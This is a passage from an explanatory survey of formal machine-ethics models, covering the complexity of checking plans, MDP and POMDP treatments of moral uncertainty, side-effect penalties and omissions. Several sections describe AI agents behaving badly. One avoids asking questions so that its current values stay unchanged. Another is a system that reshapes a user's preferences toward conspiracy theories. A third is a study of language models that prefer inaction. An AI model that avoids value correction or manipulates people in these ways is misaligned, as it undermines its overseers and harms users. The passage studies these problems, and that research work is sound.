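To test whether a plan caused a harm, the program removes actions from the plan and runs the rest. If a later action is no longer possible, the program skips it. Under the *do-no-harm principle*, a plan is permissible only if every harm in its final state would remain no matter which combination of actions the program removed. Pulling the lever violates this principle because the man on the side track would survive without the pull. Doing nothing satisfies it, even though five people die, because the plan has no actions to remove.

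The program has to try removing different combinations of actions because removing one at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a plan poisons both a person's food and their drink, and either dose would be fatal. The person survives only if the program removes both poisonings. Removing the whole plan can also miss a cause. If a plan heals an existing wound and later reopens it, the wound is there at the end with or without the plan. The harm disappears only if the program removes the second action and keeps the first.

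Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, which forbids any plan that ends in a harm that some other plan would have avoided. They name it after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. In the trolley problem, the principle forbids both options, because each ends in at least one death that the other would have avoided.

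### The cost of checking a plan

The principles differ greatly in how much computation they need. Lindner and colleagues proved a result for each.

| Principle | What the program has to examine | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each action in the plan, once | Linear time |
| Do-no-harm | Combinations of actions in the plan | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm (no harm as a means) | Combinations of effects in the plan | co-NP-complete |
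| Double effect | The same combinations, plus some quick checks | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | All states that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Alternative plans that avoid each harm | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) explains the standard classes in these terms. For a problem in co-NP, a "no" answer has a proof that a program can check quickly. Here the proof consists of one harm and one set of actions whose removal avoids it. Finding that set is the hard part, since a plan with 10 actions has 1,023 possible sets to remove and a plan with 30 has more than a billion. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method that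 always solved it would disprove the widespread belief that no such method exists.

The proof for do-no-harm uses these combinations. Keeping or removing an action is like setting a variable to true or false, so the search for a harmless version of the plan can encode the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, which is a standard hard problem.

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder still. The utilitarian check is among them because it can be used to solve any planning problem. The proof adds two new facts to the planning problem, each worth 1, and makes everything else worth 0. One new action achieves the first fact immediately, and another achieves the second only once the original goal holds. A plan that consists of the first action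 alone scores 1, so it is permissible only if no plan can score 2, that is, only if the original goal cannot be achieved. Checking whether this plan is permissible therefore determines whether the original problem has a solution, which is already a PSPACE-complete question.

The utilitarian principle, which ignores causes and intentions, is among the most computationally demanding to apply to plans. Applying it to a single choice takes little computation, because the model lists the options and the program needs only the total utility of each. In a planning problem, the program has to search for the alternatives because the problem doesn't list them.

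These results describe the worst case, and Stenseke notes that they matter little when the input is sure to be small. The trolley plan, for example, has only one action. Researchers also disagree about how computationally hard the ethical theories are. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that the 2020 journal version of the work on plans found that two forms of deontology take linear time and that utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. They contrast this with a 2005 analysis by C. J. Reynolds, in which both kinds of theory needed exponential time in the worst case.

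A system can change the planning problem so that the planner finds only permissible plans, instead of checking finished plans. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) do this for three principles. For deontology, they delete the bad actions. For utilitarianism, the planner tries for the best conceivable final state, then the next best, and so on, although the number of candidate states doubles with each added variable. For do-no-harm, they add a marker to each bad fact that records whether an action produced it, and they require that no bad fact marked as produced by an action remains at the end.

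This last change replaces the test by removal with a simpler one. A plan now causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. The new test avoids the search through combinations, but it works only if the modeller lists the harm as an effect of the action. In the trolley model that Krarup and colleagues use, pulling the lever directly makes it true that one person will die. In the 2019 model, pulling the lever only moves the lever, and an automatic event kills the man, so under the simpler test the plan would not count as causing any harm.

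## How does a POMDP represent an ethical decision?

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a world that moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly because of what an agent does. The agent in an MDP always knows the current state, while in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it has to act on incomplete evidence about it. Stenseke traces the POMDP to Åström's 1965 work on control under uncertainty, which AI researchers adapted in the 1990s.

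An MDP includes a number for how good each step is, and a solver looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. It has no separate ethical rule, unlike the event calculus and HERA systems.

### The parts of an MDP

Abel and colleagues define an MDP as a tuple `(S, A, R, T, γ)`:

- `S` is the set of states.
- `A` is the set of actions.
- `R(s, a)` is the reward for taking action `a` in state `s`.
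- `T(s, a, s')` is the probability that taking `a` in `s` leads to state `s'`.
- `γ` is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by `γ`.

A *policy* gives an action for every state. The value of a state under the best policy is

`V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s') V(s') ]`

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, it is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next, for the action that makes this total largest.

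The discount factor has moral consequences. With `γ` at 0.9, a death ten steps away counts about a third as much as a death now. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that different ways of discounting give the present different degrees of moral priority over the future.

Transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Because of this *Markov property*, the state has to include anything morally important about the past. For example, a model can treat a rescuer who caused an accident differently from a passer-by only if the state records who caused it.

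### The trolley as an MDP

The following model gives the bystander two actions, throwing the switch and waiting. The switch jams one time in ten.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley approaching | Throw | Side track (0.9) or main track (0.1) | 0 |
| Trolley approaching | Wait | Main track (1.0) | 0 |
| Trolley on side track | Either | End, with one person dead | −1 |
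| Trolley on main track | Either | End, with five people dead | −5 |

Without discounting, throwing the switch has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4 and waiting has a value of −5, so the best policy is to throw it. As in the event calculus, throwing the switch changes only the trolley's track, and the death comes a step later. The POMDP also represents the faulty switch directly, which neither of the other formalisms could do without a workaround.

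But in a POMDP, an action is only a label on a probability distribution over next states. Suppose the modeller adds the option of pushing the onlooker off the bridge, which always stops the trolley and has a reward of −1 for the one death. Pushing is then worth −1, and the best policy is to push because that is more reliable than using the switch. Renaming the action "wave" would not change the policy, since the solver uses only the probabilities and rewards.

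A modeller who thinks that pushing is worse has to encode that judgement in the rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman do this in a small grid world where a trolley advances one square at a time. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley into two people, or let it hit a larger group of X people.

| Reward under | Push the man | Divert into two people | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
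| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The zero in the last column represents the view that the agent is not responsible for harm it merely allows, and the −4 represents a special objection to pushing. The agent can act on these distinctions but did not derive them from the situation. Berreby and colleagues made much the same criticism of Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley program.

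Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a single reward function leaves only one respect in which an action can be good or bad. If someone breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child, there was still a reason to keep the promise, which may explain why they feel they should apologise. A reward of, say, 99 for the rescue could be 100 for the child minus 1 for the promise, but the total no longer contains the two parts. (Some later systems keep several rewards, or several moral theories, side by side.)

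Some rules cannot be written as rewards without changing the states. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward function can express some sets of acceptable behaviours. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case with two states in which the agent must choose a different action in each. For example, a robot that settles two disputes between Ann and Ben might be required to side with each of them once, in either order. If both orders are optimal, siding with either person must be optimal in each dispute, so siding with Ann twice is also optimal. The modeller can solve this by recording in the state who won the first dispute. An MDP can represent many moral distinctions this way, but only if the modeller knows in advance which facts about the past to record.

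### Hidden states and beliefs

A POMDP adds two parts to the tuple, making it `(S, A, T, R, γ, Ω, O)`. `Ω` is the set of observations the agent can receive, and `O` gives the probability of each observation after an action leads to a particular hidden state.

The agent's *belief* is a probability for each state it might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard rule for updating the belief `b` after action `a` and observation `o`:

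`b'(s') = O(s', a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s') b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)`

For each possible new state, the rule adds up the probabilities of reaching it from each previous state, weighted by how likely that previous state was. It multiplies the result by the probability of the observation given the new state, then divides by a constant so that the new beliefs sum to 1.

Their example is a robot in a row of four squares, the third of which is its goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look the same to it. It starts with a belief of one third in each of those three and tries to move east. This works nine times in ten, and otherwise the robot moves west. If it then doesn't see the goal, it can rule out the third square, and its beliefs in the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45.

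A policy in a POMDP cannot depend on the hidden state, so it maps the history of observations to an action. The current belief contains everything in that history relevant to the choice. A POMDP treats gathering information, such as asking for directions, like any other action. Asking is worthwhile if the benefit to later choices outweighs its drawbacks.

### Ethics as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues use a POMDP to represent an agent that doesn't know what is ethical. They assume there is one "true" ethical utility function, which assigns the correct value to each action, and they make it part of the hidden state. The agent can then learn about ethics the same way the robot learns where it is.

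Their first example, Cake or Death, comes from a paper by Stuart Armstrong, who named it after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that the ethical thing is to bake people cakes and that it is to kill them. It can bake one cake, kill three people or ask a companion which is right. The POMDP has three states:

- In `cake`, baking is ethical and has a reward of 1.
- In `death`, killing is ethical and has a reward of 3.
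- `end` is where the process stops after the agent bakes or kills.

All other rewards are 0. Asking does not change the state, and the answer is always correct. The three policies have the following values.

| Policy | Value if cake is right | Value if death is right | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake immediately | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill immediately | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 1 | 3 | 2 |

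Asking is the best action because its expected value is 2, which is 0.5 more than the agent could expect without the answer. These figures leave out discounting. Asking delays the reward by one step, so its value is really 2γ, and killing immediately would be the best policy if the discount factor γ were below 0.75.

The result also depends on a perfectly reliable companion. Suppose that the agent can ask only once and that the companion is right 70% of the time. If the companion says "cake", the agent believes with probability 0.7 that cake is right. Baking is then worth 0.7, but killing is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the agent kills three people despite the advice. It follows the advice only if the companion is right more than 75% of the time. Abel and colleagues include no penalty for killing when cake is right. A penalty of 1 would reduce the value of killing to 0.2 and reverse the decision.

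Knoks and Slavkovik make a different criticism of the example. In the model, killing three people is the right thing to do in the `death` state, and the policy that Abel and colleagues call sensible includes doing it. Knoks and Slavkovik think the policy counts as sensible only because it maximises expected reward, which is not the same as being moral. Abel and colleagues could reply that the example is deliberately absurd and tests only how the agent handles uncertainty. The example does show this, but the agent considers only the utility functions that the modeller has listed, and no observation could lead it to one outside the list.

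### When an agent gains by not asking

Armstrong's agent handles the same uncertainty differently. In Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, the agent maximises a mixture of candidate utility functions, each weighted by the probability that it is correct. Abel and colleagues call this mixture a *meta-utility function*. The agent chooses the action `a` that maximises

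`Σ P(w | e, a) Σ u(w) P(C(u) | w)`

where the outer sum is over possible worlds `w` and the inner sum is over utility functions `u`. `P(w | e, a)` is the probability of a world given the evidence `e` and the action, and `P(C(u) | w)` is the probability that `u` is correct in that world.

A small mistake in this formula makes the agent avoid asking the question. If the programmer uses the agent's present probabilities in place of `P(C(u) | w)`, the agent judges its future actions by its current values. Its probabilities are split evenly, so it values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce either one, for an average value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, for a value of 1.5, so it prefers not to ask.

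The original blog post, *Cake, or death!*, shows that the correct formula removes this problem and gives asking a value of 2. But the agent can still have a reason to avoid asking. Suppose it has worked out that the answer would be "cake", but its values will change only when it hears the answer. Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves its values evenly split, so killing three people is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore prefers not to ask, because its current goal is easier to satisfy. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would instead be too eager to ask.

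Armstrong proposes a condition, conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the probability that the agent expects to give to any utility function. Asking may move the probability of "cake is right" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the average of the possible results must still be 0.5. He then shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to hear that the moral option is the harder one. On average, the news makes neither cake nor death more likely to be right, but it reduces the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would rather not hear it. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

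Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met this stronger condition. He instead proposed an agent that is compensated whenever its utility function changes, so that it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging the change. Abel and colleagues object that such an agent has no motive to learn what is ethical, and Armstrong acknowledges that his method provides only indifference.

The POMDP avoids the problem of the predictable answer. The companion's answer depends on the hidden state, so an agent that knows the answer will be "cake" already knows that cake is right. Baking is then worth 1 and killing is worth 0, whether or not the agent asks. The agent's objective stays the same while its estimate of that objective changes. An answer it can predict with certainty gives it no new information, so it cannot gain by avoiding that answer.

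This protection depends on treating ethics as a fixed fact and people's answers as evidence about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent cannot affect it. The paper illustrates an influenceable process with a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by choosing which parent to ask. A POMDP avoids this by treating the parents' answers as more or less reliable evidence about a single true reward function, which requires the modeller to specify how reliable each parent is.

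A person's preferences are harder to treat as fixed if the machine can change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates this, and the system's reward is −100. But the content changes him, and from then on he values it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues note that adding Bob's state of mind to the model's state does not settle which of his preferences should count.

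Later research on hidden objectives uses *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment, but only the person knows the objective and the machine has to infer it. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used around ten or fewer possible objectives, whereas its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also gives the robot a belief about an objective that only the person knows.

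### The Burning Room

Abel and colleagues' second example is closer to a decision a real robot might face. A person tells a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. It can take a short route, which goes through the fire if there is one, or a long route that avoids it. It can also ask the person which matters more.

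Each state records five facts: whether there is a fire, whether the robot is destroyed, whether the object is destroyed, which of the two the person values more, and whether the person has the object. The rewards are:

- +10 for delivering the object by the short route, or +6 by the long route
- −10 if the object is destroyed
- −20 if the robot is destroyed and the person values it more than the object, or −5 if the person values the object more
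- −0.5 for asking

If there is a fire, the short route has a 70% chance of destroying the robot, and the long route has a 5% chance of losing the object because it takes longer. Without a fire, the short route is best, with a value of 10. With a fire, Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whether the person values the object more than the robot, then take the short route if so and the long route otherwise.

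No single reading of the rewards produces all the published values for a fire. The long route has a value of 5.7, which is 0.95 × 6. This leaves out the penalty for a lost object, which would reduce the value to 5.2. The short route has a value of −11 if the person values the robot more, which is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20. In this calculation, a destroyed robot does not deliver the object. But if the person values the object more, the short route has a value of 6.5, which is 10 − 0.7 × 5, and here the robot delivers the object even if the fire destroys it.

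The table shows the undiscounted results for the printed values and for two consistent readings. Abel and colleagues don't specify the robot's initial belief about the person's preference, so the table uses even odds, as in Cake or Death.

| Reading | Long route | Short route, person prefers robot | Short route, person prefers object | Ask, then take the better route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
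| As printed | 5.7 | −11 | 6.5 | 5.6 | Long route |
| A destroyed robot never delivers | 5.2 | −11 | −0.5 | 4.7 | Long route |
| The robot always delivers | 5.2 | −4 | 6.5 | 5.35 | Ask |

With the printed values, asking reduces the reward by 0.5 and then leads to 5.7 or 6.5 with equal probability, for an expected total of 5.6. The robot should therefore take the long route without asking, contrary to what Abel and colleagues conclude. Discounting would make asking even worse. Asking is the best choice only if the robot is between 62.5% and about 97% sure that the person prefers the object. Below that range it should take the long route, and above it the short one.

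If a destroyed robot never delivers the object, the long route is better whatever the person prefers, so there is no reason to ask. At even odds, asking is the best option only if the robot always delivers, and then it is better by 0.15.

The model also gives the robot no way to see whether there is a fire, because the only observations are the person's two possible answers and a blank. To ask only when there is a fire, the robot would need a further observation or would have to know already whether there is one.

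These mistakes are easy to correct and do not count against POMDPs in general, but they show how much a verdict can depend on numbers that nobody has a moral reason to prefer. With the printed values, reducing the penalty for asking from 0.5 to 0.3 would make asking the best choice. This change would not affect HERA's Pareto principle, because it uses only the signs of the utilities. A POMDP solver finds the best policy for whatever rewards it is given, and the policy alone would not show that a penalty was missing.

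In the Burning Room, the hidden fact is one person's preference, and the model treats that preference as what is ethical. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach such an agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree.

Robotics researchers now use the same comparison for practical questions. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) models the choice between exploring alone and calling a person as a POMDP whose hidden state includes whether help would be useful. The robot learns to estimate how well each option would turn out, so nobody has to write those estimates by hand.

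In *MIGU* (2026), a robot that is unsure what an instruction refers to asks a question only if asking has a higher expected value than acting on its best guess. To simplify the calculation, it keeps the most probable interpretations until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and ignores the rest. This may do little harm when the risk is picking up the wrong cup. But in the Burning Room, a robot using this rule that was 90% sure the person preferred the object would ignore the other possibility and walk into the fire, although on the printed values it should have asked.

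## How does each formalism represent a failure to act?

Consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and most of their critics disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels sees no moral difference and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that harming someone requires a stronger justification than failing to save them, but that the two may be equally bad when there is no justification at all.

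Frances Kamm changes the trolley problem so that there are five people on each track. If doing and allowing were morally the same, the bystander would be free to throw the switch or leave it, but it seems clear that they must not throw it. A machine that only counts deaths permits both options, because five people die either way. It therefore treats doing and allowing as morally the same, as consequentialists do, though its designer may never have thought about the distinction. A model in which inaction has no consequences builds in the opposite view, so a rule against causing harm would excuse Jones, who lets his cousin drown in James Rachels's example.

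The distinction between doing and allowing also doesn't quite match the distinction between action and inaction. In Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. In Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor lets a child starve by phoning a lawyer to cancel a regular payment. Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases, so a formalism that records only whether an agent acted doesn't fully settle the moral question.

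### Omissions as events in the event calculus

Berreby and colleagues treat omissions as a kind of event. To avoid the philosophical trouble with "negative events", they tie each omission to a particular action, so that `omit(D,X)` is agent D's omission of the action `act(D,X)`. The main rule, slightly simplified, is:

`complete(omit(D,X),T) :- complete(act(D,X),T), not performs(act(D,X),T), not overtaken(act(D,X),T).`

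In words, an agent omits an action when its preconditions hold, no other event overtakes it and the agent does not perform it.

As printed, the condition about overtaking has no effect, because another event can overtake an action only if the action is "possible", which in this program requires the agent to perform it. Suppose a safety mechanism locks the switch at the moment when the bystander could have thrown it, and locking has priority. Throwing the switch would have failed, but the program still classifies the bystander's failure to throw it as an omission.

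Two more rules give the omission the opposite effects to the action, so whatever the action would have made false, the omission makes true, and vice versa. For example, omitting to turn off a light has the effect that the light is on. The light was already on, so nothing in the room changes, but the program can now trace the light's staying on to an event.

In the trolley scenario, throwing the switch moves the train from the main track to the side track. Omitting to throw it therefore has the effect that the train is on the main track. The program can trace a chain from this effect to the crash into the five people, so it counts the omission as causing their deaths. The omission also has the effect that the train is not on the side track, so it counts as preventing a crash into the people there. The program therefore credits the bystander with saving them, even though they would have been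 in danger only if the bystander had thrown the switch.

A bystander who stands still makes a separate omission for each action that was possible, including pushing the person off the bridge. A bystander who throws the switch also omits to push. But under these rules, omitting to push does not cause the deaths of the five. Its only effects are that the person stays on the bridge and off the track, and the crash into the five requires neither. A but-for test would count the omission as a cause, because the push would have saved the five.

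Berreby and colleagues make an action unavailable immediately after an agent omits it, so that the same omission does not recur at every time point. Oddly, this means that a rescuer who fails to throw a rope at time 0 cannot throw it at time 1, but can at time 2.

Removing the block would cause a different problem. An omission is supposed to leave the world as it was, but it has the same priority over other events as the omitted action. If throwing the switch has priority over the train's movement, as in the French version of the scenario, omitting to throw it also delays the train by one time point. Without the block, the omission would keep recurring and the train would never leave.

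### Refraining as an action in HERA

HERA represents refraining with its own action variable. Lindner and colleagues explain that "not throwing the switch" would be too vague in a model with more than two options, because an agent who pushes someone also does not throw the switch. They also want the model to reflect the view that refraining never directly causes harm, although it may let harm happen.

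Their but-for test shows how this works. If the bystander refrains, `refrain` is true and `throw` is false, so the equation `five_die := ¬throw` makes `five_die` true. The table shows the program's results for two possible causes of the deaths.

| Possible cause | Intervention | Value of `throw` | Value of `five_die` | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refrain` | Make `refrain` false | False | True | No |
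| `¬throw` | Make `throw` true | True | False | Yes |

Deleting the refraining does not make the bystander throw the switch, so the five still die. Both interventions also produce situations the model does not list as options. The bystander neither refrains nor throws the switch in one, and does both in the other.

The result depends on how the modeller writes the equation. With `five_die := refrain`, each available option would have the same outcome as before, but refraining would now be a but-for cause of the five deaths. The model's predictions about who dies therefore cannot show which equation is right. Lindner and colleagues chose theirs because of a view about refraining.

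This choice is a problem for the principle of double effect, which assesses an action partly by its direct consequences. Refraining has none, so the table of verdicts in the 2017 paper marks the principle as "not applicable" to refraining in all three dilemmas, but the paper's text calls refraining permissible in the trolley and lying dilemmas. Taken literally, the formula would forbid refraining, because the agent has to intend some good consequence and can intend only what its action influences.

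HERA therefore separates acting from refraining more sharply than doing from allowing. Under HERA, if Bennett's benefactor cancels the payment and the child starves, the cancellation is an action and a but-for cause of the death, but a parent who doesn't feed a child causes nothing by refraining.

### Doing nothing as a baseline in an MDP

In the trolley MDP, waiting is an action like any other. The formalism doesn't mark it as inaction, so any moral difference between killing and letting die has to be encoded in the rewards.

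The modeller can, however, designate one action as doing nothing and measure the effects of other actions against it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define a *no-op* action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Their agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for side effects:

`r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})`

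Here `s_{t+1}` is the state that results from the action, `s'_{t+1}` is a *baseline* state for comparison, `d` measures the difference between them, and `β` is the weight of the penalty. The proposed measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states.

They tested three baselines in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. In another, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward. The table gives the results for the version of the measure that also counts how long it takes to reach each state.

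| Baseline | State used for comparison | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Agent takes the sushi off the belt | Agent saves the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

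With the starting state as the baseline, the agent counts the person's meal as damage and prevents it. With the inaction baseline, the agent counts the intact vase as a side effect, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. So the agent collects the reward and then returns the vase to the belt. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, as long as the agent also simulates the delayed effects of each action.

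This baseline has its own problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) cites the lack of a penalty for not acting as one reason to use it, but this also means that a failure to help never counts as an effect.

This is especially awkward when the agent created the danger. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner (not Felix Lindner of the HERA project), Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel it. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to close the door, whereas the law is generally lenient about omissions but makes an exception for people who created the danger.

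Doing nothing may also be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment causes a crash. If the no-op is the baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would ruin everything in the car anyway. A baseline of following the road would work better, but a baseline that suits every task is hard to define. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another possible reference point, an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

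Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they define doing harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened in the agent's absence. Shelly Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who then starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so this comparison implies that the king killed him. If we instead compare the refusal with the king sitting still, the brother starves either way, so the king merely let him die. The second answer seems right here, but sitting still is a bad baseline when the agent is already on top of someone and suffocating them, because staying still would continue the harm.

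The choice of reference action also affects medical decisions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) counts an action as harmful if the patient's outcome is worse than it would have been under a reference action. In its example, where medication is the reference, giving four patients surgery at two successive stages has the best total outcome, 30, but surgery does worse than medication in half of the cases. Using medication at the second stage reduces the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. If surgery were the reference, medication would count as harmful for every patient who would have done better with surgery.

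Someone with an interest in the result could exploit this freedom. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes charging for the side effects of AI agents' actions, fixes the no-op in a contract so that the operator cannot see the charge and then choose a different no-op to lower it.

Penalising only actions also encourages an agent to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising actions but never omissions, and only alongside a reward for completing the task. In every run that used the penalty alone, task success fell to zero.

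Language models can show a preference for inaction even without an explicit baseline. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each dilemma in two versions with opposite defaults. In one version, a friend will put down an injured deer only if the agent tells them to. In the other, the friend will do it unless the agent stops them. A model that favors putting the deer down should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Answering no to both means preferring inaction whatever happens to the deer. The eight models tested answered no both times in between 6% and 55% of scenarios. The average was about 30% on these scenarios, which were selected as likely to provoke the bias, and 17% on a random sample. None of the eight was among the strongest models of 2026.

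### Omissions in a Kantian logic

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a 2026 paper on judging actions together with their purposes, represents agent `a`'s omission of action `b` as `¬Does(a,b)`. Its logic, FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), allows both actions and omissions to be causes. The paper acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether omissions can be causes, but argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally and that accepting such examples means accepting omissions as causes.

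FULL's notion of an omission is broader than the event calculus's, because `¬Does(a,b)` is true of anyone who does not perform the action, including people who could not have performed it. FULL's notion of a cause is weaker than a but-for cause. If an omission causes a fact, one can infer in FULL that the fact is true whenever the agent omits the action, but not that acting would have made it false. The modeller has to supply the causal laws, since the logic does not determine which omissions cause which facts.

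The paper works through three examples, and the one about an omission concerns a woman called Karli who decides never to help others so that she has time for leisure. To test this, FULL combines her plan with a world in which everyone who wants leisure acts the same way. The proof has four steps:

1. Everyone wants leisure, so in that world nobody helps anybody.
2. Every living agent needs help from someone else at some point, so Karli is not alive.
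3. Wanting anything requires being alive, so Karli must be alive to have her plan.
4. These conclusions contradict each other, so her plan is impermissible.

The proof shows that an omission is wrong without identifying a victim or using the claim that Karli's failure to help causes anyone's death. FULL then derives a duty to help someone, but the formula keeps the original purpose. Taken literally, it means that Karli has a duty to help someone for the purpose of having time for leisure.

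### The objection from too many absences

If omissions can be causes, an event may have far too many causes. Anna's plant would have lived if she had watered it, but it would also have lived if Jeff Bezos had. By the but-for test, his failure to water it caused its death as much as hers did, and so did everyone else's.

One response is to deny that absences cause anything. The philosopher Beebee argues that when plants die because nobody watered them, the failure to water them did not cause their death. On this view, an absence can help explain an event without being one of its causes.

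Another response is to count only some absences as causes. *Absence and Abnormality* describes Sarah McGrath's proposal, which adds to the but-for test the condition that the missing event would have been a *normal* way to prevent the outcome. Owners normally water their own plants, so Anna's failure to water hers counts as a cause, while Bezos's does not because it would be very strange for him to water Anna's plant. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what people are supposed to do. These can differ: if Anna neglects all her plants, watering this one would be unusual even though she is supposed to do it.

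The event calculus removes some of the surplus omissions by requiring that the agent could have acted. This excludes someone on the other side of the world but not the neighbour with a hose. The number of remaining omissions depends on which agents and actions the modeller has listed. Leaving Bezos out of the model has the same result as applying McGrath's condition, but it leaves unstated the judgement that his inaction is irrelevant.

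Adding McGrath's condition explicitly would conflict with Berreby and colleagues' plan to keep ethics out of the causal model. A program could estimate from data how often neighbours water each other's plants, but it would need a social or moral rule to determine whose job it was. To preserve the separation, a designer could have the causal model derive every omission and have the ethical rules assign responsibility for the plant's death only to those who had a duty to water it.

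## Which action is the cause when several would have been enough?

The but-for test can give an event too many causes, as it does with Anna's plant, or give a harm no cause at all. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village that gets its drinking water from a lake and can purify it only if pollution stays below a threshold. Two factories discharge wastewater into the lake. One makes speakers for an online shop, and its wastewater alone is enough to reach the threshold. The other makes life-saving medicines. Its wastewater would also be enough on its own, because the treatment works that normally cleans it has been out of order since the start of the month.

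Suppose the speaker factory starts production and the medicine factory follows a few hours later. This is *preemption*, because the speaker factory's waste does the damage before the other factory's waste can. If both factories start at the same moment, the village still loses its water, but the case is called *duplication*.

Neither factory is a but-for cause in either case. If the speaker factory had stayed idle, the medicine factory's waste would have cut off the water, and vice versa. Sarmiento and colleagues expect a good test to pick out the speaker factory alone under preemption and both factories under duplication.

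Describing the harm more precisely only partly fixes the but-for test. It makes the speaker factory a cause, because that factory made the village lose its water in the morning rather than the afternoon. But it doesn't help when both factories start together. It also makes a cause of anything that changes the time of a harm, so a doctor who kept a patient alive for an extra day would be a cause of the patient's death.

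HERA's boat dilemma has the same problem. The biggest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them into the sea does not count as causing their death. Lindner and colleagues accept this result and cite it in explaining why the principle of double effect permits the throw.

Failing to count the throw as a cause of the death can change the verdict. In HERA's version of double effect, the consequences that an action causes must have a total utility above zero. The three survivors contribute +3, which is enough whether or not the program subtracts 1 for the death. With only one other person on board, the total would be +1 without the death and 0 with it, so the throw would be permissible only because the death wasn't counted. Permitting it may still be right, since the person would have drowned anyway, but that is a moral argument about a killing, and the program doesn't represent the throw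 as one.

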